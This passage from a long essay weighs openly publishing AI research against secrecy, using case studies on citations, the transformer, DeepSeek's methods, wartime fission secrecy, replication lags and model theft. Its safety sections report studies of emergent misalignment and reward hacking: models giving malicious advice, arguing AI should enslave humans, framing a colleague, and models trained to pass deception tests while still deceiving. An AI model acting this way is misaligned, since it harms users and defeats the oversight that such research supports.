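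The main change was in who did the research and what they studied. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the mouse study, reports that most of the new citations came from researchers and institutions that had not used the mice before. These newcomers also brought new topics. New keywords became rarer over time in papers on knock-out mice, but more common in papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice. This makes sense, because a laboratory with an unproven idea is less likely than an established one to pay a large fee to try it. An earlier version of the study, which Williams cites, found that citations rose by 20% to 40%. Researchers did not create fewer new mice of these types after the agreements, so weaker rights do not seem to have discouraged them.

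Celera's data and the papers on the mice were already public, so neither case is really about secrecy. They are more like a published AI training method that only a few organisations have the chips to run. The people most likely to take the method in a new direction may not be able to try it at full scale.

Most of the effects in these studies are between about 15% and 40%, but the studies measure follow-on work on particular results. The speed of a whole field may change less, because an inventor who can't build on a hidden patent can work on something else. Gross notes that the kinds of technology with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been limited. If openness did make an entire field 25% faster, work that would have taken ten years would take eight. That would matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI soon, though it is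 much smaller than the difference between having AGI and not having it.

### How AI developers have used published methods

The best-known published method in modern AI is the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier language networks mostly read a passage one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which lets developers spread the work over many chips. Vaswani's group designed it for translation and trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips.

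OpenAI used the transformer a year later for its first GPT model, which learned to predict the next word in a large collection of books. Google's BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, followed in October 2018. Neither was a translation system; as with the mice, researchers applied the method to problems its inventors had not been working on. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was a transformer and disclosed almost nothing else about how it had built the model.

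We can't compare this history with one in which Google kept the transformer secret. Other researchers were already combining attention, the transformer's central mechanism, with older networks, so someone else might have found the design soon anyway.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a more recent case. It published its methods in detail, and other developers have reported using them. One is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek described in February 2024. When developers train a model by rewarding good answers, they often train a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO doesn't need the second network, because the model writes several answers to the same question and the training compares each answer's score with the group's average. In its May 2025 technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba reported using GRPO to train the model's reasoning. A month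 later the French company Mistral reported using GRPO, with several changes, for its first reasoning model, Magistral.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reused much of the design of DeepSeek-V3. Its July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a similar architecture, seven months after DeepSeek published its own. Both models use a DeepSeek technique that compresses what the model stores about earlier text. Both also consist largely of "experts", smaller networks of which only a few are active for any one word. Based on its own experiments, Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention units in each layer. It could concentrate on these changes because it did not have to work out the rest of the design again.

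In September 2025, DeepSeek published a form of attention that saves computing power by using only the most relevant parts of a long text. The Chinese company Z.ai used the technique in GLM-5 and reported in early 2026 that it cut the cost of training and running the model.

These credits show that the methods were useful to competitors, but not how much time they saved, since some of the companies might soon have found their own solutions. The credits come from developers that publish detailed reports, so they leave out any use by companies that don't.

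### Ideas from many, computing power for a few

DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it estimated would cost $5.6 million to rent, not counting earlier experiments. A well-funded start-up could afford to follow that recipe, unlike a hobbyist. Larger models cost much more to train.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some methods also become more valuable as computing power grows. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other known innovations added less than another tenfold. Larger experiments explained much of the rest, because the advantage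 of transformers over LSTMs, the older networks that read text in sequence, grew with scale. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

That result partly answers whether AGI depends on one trick or many parts. In this period, one published idea produced a larger gain than all the others combined, which is closer to what advocates of secrecy expect than to Goertzel's picture of many components. But most of the gain went to developers with very large amounts of computing power. Estimates at that scale extrapolate from smaller experiments, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

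In *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, they attribute 80% to 90% of the differences in performance to the computing power used in training. Behind the frontier, better methods greatly reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. This suggests that a published method would be more useful to a smaller developer trying to match existing models with less computing power than to a rival trying to take the lead. The analysis relies on estimates of computing power for many closed models. A new idea as important as the transformer could also still change which developers lead.

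Discovering a method often takes much less computing power than using it at full scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A group with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips, which many university laboratories could obtain, could have developed about half of them. Open publication in AI therefore tends to pass ideas from the many groups that can discover them to the few that can use them at full scale. If everyone stopped publishing, the largest developers would lose a source of ideas, but they could recover some of those ideas by hiring the people who have them.

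### The physicists who tried to stop

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice after the discovery of fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris suggesting that physicists might keep any such finding from Germany. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to delay publication. Several physicists in Britain were also willing to cooperate.

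Joliot-Curie's group published anyway. In March they reported that fission releases neutrons, and in April they estimated about 3.5 per fission, which was somewhat too high but more than enough to suggest that a chain reaction was possible. They told Szilard's side that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The Columbia physicists then published as well. Within days of the April paper, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium's possible uses, including explosives.

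The second attempt at secrecy went better, partly because the war had begun. In 1940 Fermi's group found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and at Szilard's urging they kept this to themselves. That June two physicists in California published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Scientists complied voluntarily, and fission largely disappeared from the journals.

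Historians disagree about what the silence achieved. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project instead relied on heavy water, which was scarce. In *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), Spencer Weart thought that withholding the American result may therefore have mattered a good deal. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, gives more weight to cost. Another German physicist had pointed out the problem with impurities, but army officials judged heavy water cheaper, and in 1942 they decided that nuclear weapons would not arrive in time to affect the war.

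Secrecy about fission research also helped reveal the bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression fits this case well.

The United States moved quickly despite the silence, testing a bomb in July 1945, about five years after the journals began holding papers back. The Manhattan Project had huge funding and employed many of the scientists who would otherwise have been reading one another's papers. A closed project of that size can replace much of what open literature provides, at least for a few years and with a clear goal. A small AI laboratory that stops publishing can't expect the same, although a company with thousands of researchers might come closer.

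### Faster toward what?

The economists count patents, papers and products, and for their purposes more is usually better. Citation counts give the same weight to later inventions that make a technology safer and those that make it more destructive. For AGI, that difference matters most, and faster research could produce more of either kind. Even if publication sped up safety and capability research by the same proportion, governments and the public would have fewer years to prepare for the results.

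## Does publication help safety work more than dangerous use?

The same published method can help one reader make AI safer and another do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare the two effects. A year earlier, OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments would apply to AI.

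This comparison covers only security. A publication that harms security on balance might still be worthwhile for other benefits, such as economic growth.

### Attackers, defenders and patches

On the attackers' side, the first factor is whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the possibility that another research group might soon publish the same thing, because if every laboratory used that excuse, they would all publish. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule for a field, but it overstates what one laboratory can prevent by keeping quiet while the others keep publishing.

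The second factor is whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or know-how that the paper doesn't supply. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers. For example, a forger can learn what to avoid from a description of how to detect AI-written text.

Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". In Bostrom's model of an AGI that needs several ideas, publication also matters most to middling groups. Which groups fall in the zone depends on which part of a design is published. A new insight helps strong groups that had almost found it, code helps weaker groups that couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help groups that can't afford the training run.

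The same two factors apply to defenders, but so do three others: how many more people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. All three favor defenders when the problem is a software flaw. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

Defences are harder to find in some other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys and replace the locks by hand. There is still no vaccine for HIV. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles these cases because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial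 speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

An AGI design is even less like a software flaw, because people can use it to build something new. Defenders can fix a flaw in software they already own, but the original researchers can't patch the versions other groups build from their design.

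### One design, factor by factor

Suppose the thirty researchers publish their training method, which cuts the cost of general AI to a tenth.

| Factor | Software flaw | The cheaper training method | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful | A hostile government might, a criminal group wouldn't | How close others are to the idea |
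| Can they use it? | Often at once, with ready-made code | Only with a data centre | Whether the method works at large scale, and what a tenth of the cost comes to |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Not always, since many flaws stay hidden | Large developers might, universities probably wouldn't | How close others are to the idea |
| Will more people look for a solution? | Yes, starting with the software maker | Yes, if they have enough chips to experiment | How small a model can show the problem |
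| Is there a solution? | Yes, a patch | None known that would work against every hostile user, perhaps one for an unsafe system | Whether anyone can make AGI safe in time |
| Will it spread? | Mostly by automatic update | Only if each developer adopts it | What safety costs in money and delay |

Some of these questions can be investigated before deciding, for example by counting the organisations with enough chips or testing the method on a larger model. But whether publication does more good than harm depends on whether a safety solution exists, which is a guess. Security researchers can look up how long past patches took, but there are no past AGIs to compare. If outside researchers could find a cheap way to make the system safe within a year, publication might prevent more harm than it causes. If they couldn't, it would give attackers and careless developers the method while helping defenders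 very little.

### Misuse and accidents

Arguments about publication often merge the danger of deliberate misuse, where somebody builds an AGI to do harm, with the danger of an accident, where a well-meaning developer builds a system it can't keep safe. Shevlane and Dafoe designed their framework for misuse but suggest in an appendix that it also applies to accidents. They mention biology laboratories with poor safety standards, and the student behind the Morris worm, who meant it to be harmless but found that it spread far more aggressively than he expected.

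Publishing a safety method along with an AGI design does little to prevent misuse, because a hostile builder can leave the safety method out. Other defences are needed, such as controls on chips, better-protected targets and policing. The people responsible for these defences need to know that the design exists, what it can do and how much computing power it takes, but they have little use for the technical details.

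Publication helps more against accidents than against misuse. Accidents come from faults in the system, people who want to fix those faults may need the method, and a well-meaning developer will want the fix. But publication also increases the number of developers who could cause an accident. Suppose four developers would have the method anyway, and each has a 2% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 8%. If publication raises the number of developers to ten, the total rises to about 18% unless outside safety work also makes each developer safer. To bring the total back to 8%, that work would have to cut each developer's risk from 2% to about 0.8%.

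These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the developers' risks are independent. It still shows that publication lowers the overall risk only if the resulting research improves safety by more than publication multiplies the number of builders, and only if the builders apply it. Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't want to hurt anyone, would presumably install a safeguard that caused no delay and skip one that delayed him by six months.

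A developer can also look for a fix before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a text generator that produces offensive language, whose makers could delay publication until they had fixed it. A developer who did this with an AGI design would go without outside help when it might be most valuable.

### What outsiders have learned from open models

Some of the best recent evidence that openness helps safety research comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task starts behaving badly on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026), the trained model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions,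 while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but behaved badly in response to harmless ones. Ordinary jailbreaking is different because it gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

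OpenAI had published neither GPT-4o's weights nor its recipe, but it sold a service that let customers train the model further, and this was enough to discover emergent misalignment. Explaining the effect required a model's weights. With these, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that a model can learn the narrow bad habit alone, but that general bad behaviour is a more stable and efficient solution.

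OpenAI researchers then followed up on the finding by training models to give wrong information about any one of several subjects. They saw the same effect, which also appeared in a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Inside the model they identified a "toxic persona", a pattern of activity that predicted the bad behaviour, and they could reduce the behaviour by targeting that pattern. Outsiders had found a problem and a leading developer worked on a remedy, which is what advocates of publication hope for.

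In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during its real training process later misbehaved in unrelated situations. This cheating, known as reward hacking, means passing the tests without solving the problem. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wanted to study the cause, but Anthropic had withheld the weights of its Claude models and the details of their training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they had to rebuild the experiment from publicly available parts.

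The group used four open models. Two came from the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish every stage of training, so the group could add its own material partway through. It trained the models to solve programming problems with a method derived from DeepSeek's GRPO. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described ways to cheat and told the model not to use them. In another, the group first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that mentioned the cheats.

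Most of the models learned to cheat, but they did not consistently misbehave elsewhere. In the version with invented documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. Their average misalignment rate over six tests was between 6% and 13%. Much of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a report on another outside experiment, points out that Anthropic had seen strong misalignment across all its tests.

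Outsiders can't tell whether the gap comes from the model, the programming tasks or some other part of Anthropic's training. Other developers need to know which it is to judge whether their own models are at risk. This is a good argument for publishing more about how models are built and trained, since weights alone may not be enough. For example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined open-weight models but could not rule out that the test questions were in their training data.

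However, none of this work required a new AGI design. Researchers made most of these discoveries with existing methods on models well behind the frontier, and they could continue to do so even if the thirty researchers kept their method secret. The case for publishing the new method is much stronger if it creates problems that older models don't have, because nobody outside the group could study those problems without the method.

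### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A single piece of work can be both safety research and capability research. Training on human feedback is the best-known example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach goals that nobody could write down precisely.

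In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT later that year, and the product's success drew in competitors and investors. Some safety researchers concluded that the method had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Its defenders reply that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, that somebody would have developed the method anyway, and that more ambitious safety techniques build on it. Neither side can show what would have happened without it, but the history shows that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because getting a model to do what people want is both a safety goal and something customers pay for.

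A similar dispute concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) argued that there is no general answer, because only some findings help safety much more than capability. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people first. They knew of only two capability papers that owed much to interpretability, but warned that a few findings would account for most of the impact. A record of publishing minor results without harm is therefore weak evidence that publishing a major one would be safe.

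One commenter replied that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing was clearly good for relative progress. Another thought that any insight deep enough to help control a network would also help improve it, just as the same quantum mechanics applies to both reactors and bombs. If the second commenter is right, interpretability looked harmless in 2023 mainly because it didn't yet work very well.

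James Payor admired Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside transformer networks, but thought publishing it had been harmful. He thought it could attract people to safety research but had also inspired attempts at better architectures. A reader quoting the blogger 1a3orn answered that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use and adjust them. On this view, letting everyone look inside their models would be worth having AI capabilities arrive six months early. Soares told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would prefer a large community that shared its findings freely among its members but not outside it, and promised not to use them to build more capable AI.

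Researchers had already started using interpretability to design new architectures. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses one, H3, which had helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post, although Chan thought the example should not change anyone's mind much. A clearer case is Mamba, a rival to the transformer. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of Mamba's design to the discovery of "induction heads", components that help a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Older designs of Mamba's type had no equivalent mechanism. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly credits close study of attention with many fundamental improvements.

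Orgad and colleagues also cite a survey in which most citations of interpretability papers credited them with ideas, not with changes to how anyone built or trained a model. They mainly complain that the field has had too little practical effect of any kind. So the gains in both capability and safety have been real but few, which fits the commenter's suggestion that the two rise together.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes using signals from inside a model to reward it for making factually correct claims. A model that makes fewer false claims is both safer and easier to sell. Hobbhahn and Chan had another concern about methods like this. If researchers publish a test for deception and developers then train their models against it, the models may learn to pass the test while still deceiving people, which would make the test useless.

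### What many reviewers can find

Hibbard and Goertzel wanted open designs partly because more reviewers would find more faults. If a hundred reviewers can examine a fault independently and each has a 2% chance of noticing it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. But if the fault appears only in a trained system and only three organisations can afford to train one, the chance falls to about 6%.

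Readers can spot some faults from a paper alone, such as a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour, a safety test that measures the wrong thing, or a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Golechha and colleagues found that the tests they took from Anthropic sometimes marked gibberish, confusion or academic discussion as misaligned, and corrected the grading. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* complained that the most dramatic results in the first paper on the subject relied on hand-picked test questions, and that the cleanest attempts with one open model produced misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. Anyone could make this criticism from the published papers without training a model.

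Other faults take experiments to find. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that an apparent cure for misalignment depended on the length of the training answers. The group trained an open model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. Misaligned answers dropped sharply after only 40 examples of good advice, and the second round of risky advice failed to bring them back. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the group made them similar in length, it could misalign the model again. A developer that had relied on the apparent cure would have been wrong about how safe its model was.

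Experts may fail to predict a training method's effects even when they know exactly what it involves. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a pre-registered survey in which experts did not predict that training on narrowly harmful data would produce such broad misbehaviour. That training procedure can be described in a sentence, and an AGI design would be far harder to judge by reading it.

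Reviewers may also repeat each other's mistakes. Rao and colleagues used the same eight test questions as earlier studies, which makes their results easier to compare but carries over any weakness in the questions. Results are harder to compare when studies use different methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods were too inconsistent to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to review one another's work continuously and develop common guidelines.

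If an AGI design were published, reviewers could immediately start working on the faults visible in it and train small versions to look for others. But if the most dangerous faults appear only at full scale, nobody can find them until someone builds the full system, and after publication the first to build it may be a careless developer.

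## How soon do withheld ideas reach other developers anyway?

Withholding an AGI design is only useful while other developers lack it, so the value of secrecy depends on the replication lag, the time between one group achieving a result and another matching it. If the thirty researchers keep their cheaper training method secret, a rival, even a careless one, might still discover it independently, work it out after hearing that it exists, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. A rival could also copy some of their model's abilities by training on its answers.

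### Finding it again

Independent discovery is easiest to see when two groups publish at the same time. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot posted papers within days of each other on processing long texts with less computation. Both divided the text into blocks and trained the model to pick out the few blocks that mattered for each word. Moonshot said it was already using its version in its Kimi chatbot, so it can't have taken the idea from DeepSeek's paper. If either company had kept the idea secret, the other would still have had it.

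These coincidences are a biased sample, because an idea that only one group found leaves no second paper. Some secrets in cryptography lasted longer. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found the encryption method now called RSA. Three researchers at MIT rediscovered it in 1977, and GCHQ didn't reveal that it had been first until 1997. IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept quiet about it after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Academics didn't publish the technique until 1990. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, while thousands of researchers now look for better ways to train AI, so rediscovery in AI probably takes far less than four or sixteen years. But these cases suggest that a secret lasts longer when outsiders don't suspect there is anything to find.

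Rivals usually do suspect that an advance is possible, because developers announce their results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a "four minute mile" effect in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can match it, so they put great effort into trying. Its example is AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind showed its results at a conference in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until the following July. Within seven months of the first results, a small academic team had come close to reproducing the system. The team had DeepMind's brief outline of how the system worked, so it knew more than that the result was possible. Cases where rivals know only that are hard to find, since few developers announce a result without some hint of how they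 got it.

### Staff, stolen files and copied answers

California, where many AI companies are based, won't enforce a contract that stops somebody from joining a competitor. Employees who move can use their general skills but not their old employer's trade secrets, and companies sue over which is which. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it didn't identify misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it.

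The lawsuits cover one company's allegations about files. A researcher who remembers which of ten approaches worked could save a new employer months of experiments without copying anything, and nobody could easily prove it. Memory may well be the most important route for ideas to move between leading developers, but it is the hardest to measure.

The evidence of theft is firmer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The material described the chips, networks and software Google uses to train large AI models. It would have been more useful for building a data centre than for learning a new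 training method. The verdict shows that an insider could keep copying secrets for most of a year, even at a company as rich as Google, but not that either Chinese company saved any time as a result.

A rival can also copy a model's behaviour without learning the withheld ideas behind it. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Epoch AI reports an estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model.

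DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against 97.3% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on the same test, but only 33.8% on difficult science questions, against 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI guesses that this technique, called distillation, can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks, though probably not ten times. A company that relies on distillation gets the original model's abilities without necessarily learning how its developer produced them, so it may need another model to copy next year.

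### How long rivals have taken

| Result | What the developer released at the time | Who matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper and a small version of the model | Two students at Brown University | 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper, followed by paid access | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper, followed by paid access | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months |
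| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results and access, almost nothing about the method | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper with an outline of the code, limited use through a website | Chai-1 and Boltz-1 | 4 and 6 months |
| o1, September 2024 | Test results, general approach and access | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months, but not on every test |

The lags do not correspond closely to how much each developer published. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper, yet nearly two years passed before anyone gave outside researchers a comparable model. OpenAI said much less about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek roughly matched that model in four months. Cost explains much of the difference.

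The two students rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld, using only about $50,000 worth of computing and a dataset they made to imitate OpenAI's. After Nvidia released Megatron-LM, its code for training large language models, one of the students said "a high school student could do it" with that code and enough money.

GPT-3 was about a hundred times as large as GPT-2. In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread. He estimated that computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that the total was nearer $49 million with earlier experiments and failed attempts. Meta's replication two years later cost about $6 million in all, mainly because chips had improved and other groups had released tools and findings. Cottier concluded that lack of computing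 power held developers back most, followed by lack of experience in training very large models. Data and ideas mattered much less, since data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public.

Replication was hard without those resources. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to copy GPT-3 with chips that a cloud company lent it for free, but its largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, small company or independent group had independently built a model comparable to GPT-3 in the two years after the GPT-3 paper.

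Cottier guesses in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) that knowing about GPT-3 brought Google's and DeepMind's own large models forward by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to eighteen months. Both already had the chips, data and engineers, but in his view they weren't convinced that simply making language models larger would be so useful and predictable. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out but that it added "an organizational push". Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from those of inside information and publicity.

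Of the factors he identified as speeding up the spread, publicity about GPT-3 mattered most. Most of the excitement came after people started posting what they had made with paid access to the model. OpenAI could have withheld the paper and still caused much of that excitement, because selling access to a model reveals what is possible.

Cottier also asked what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier one on scaling laws, the regular way performance improves with computing power. He thought another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, again with a range of one to eighteen months. To estimate how surprising GPT-3 was, he combined two projections of computing trends with a comment from a researcher who had trained large models, and concluded that it arrived about eleven months earlier than people in the field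 would have expected. The three estimates were 25, 2 and 12 months, so the average is little more than an informed guess, though it fits his view that OpenAI was ahead mostly because it was willing to spend more.

Secrets also become easier to work out as other people publish complementary work, which Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but Megatron-LM did much of the same job, and Meta, EleutherAI and the French-backed BLOOM project all built on Megatron-LM. A single developer can't prevent this, even by keeping its own data, tools and test results private.

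Developers have also delayed papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine. He thinks both delays slowed rivals significantly, though he didn't calculate by how much. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, he found that researchers at leading companies still had strong reasons to publish details of their models and training, but he was 70% confident that the leaders would become more secretive. Within months, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that disclosed almost nothing about the model's design or training.

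### o1 and AlphaFold 3

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available "reasoning" model, meaning a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results) and published graphs showing that performance rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It kept the training details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, which it said was partly for competitive advantage.

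On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and an account of its training. Moonshot reported a reasoning model the same day. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because he knew the withheld ideas and had no commercial reason to credit a competitor. But the discovery was not fully independent, because OpenAI had already shown everyone which direction to search in by publishing its graphs.

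How fully R1 caught up depends on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but didn't fully catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but people do tend to announce that a rival has caught up well before customers would switch to it.

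R1's release also tested how quickly others could use a published method. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University complained that DeepSeek's report left out details they needed. When they first tried GRPO, the method DeepSeek had described, their model scored 30 on a mathematics competition, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's own model of the same size. They had to work out several corrections before they reached 50. This was two months after R1's release, even though the group was well equipped, had DeepSeek's report and was working with a model much smaller than R1.

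AlphaFold 3 extended DeepMind's earlier system from proteins to their interactions with DNA, drugs and other molecules. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind provided a step-by-step outline instead of the code and let scientists run a limited number of predictions on a website. More than a thousand scientists signed a protest. In September, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a model of similar accuracy. DeepMind released its code for academic use in November, and a few days later MIT researchers released Boltz-1, which companies could also use. Withholding the code and weights had delayed commercial users by about six months. The outline and the modest cost of training a protein model helped other developers catch up.

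### How far behind are rivals now?

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

By Epoch AI's lenient standard, an open model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows from four months to six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier. The average difference in score between open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore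 support an estimate of four, six or eight months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in offensive cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills for the newer GLM-5.3.

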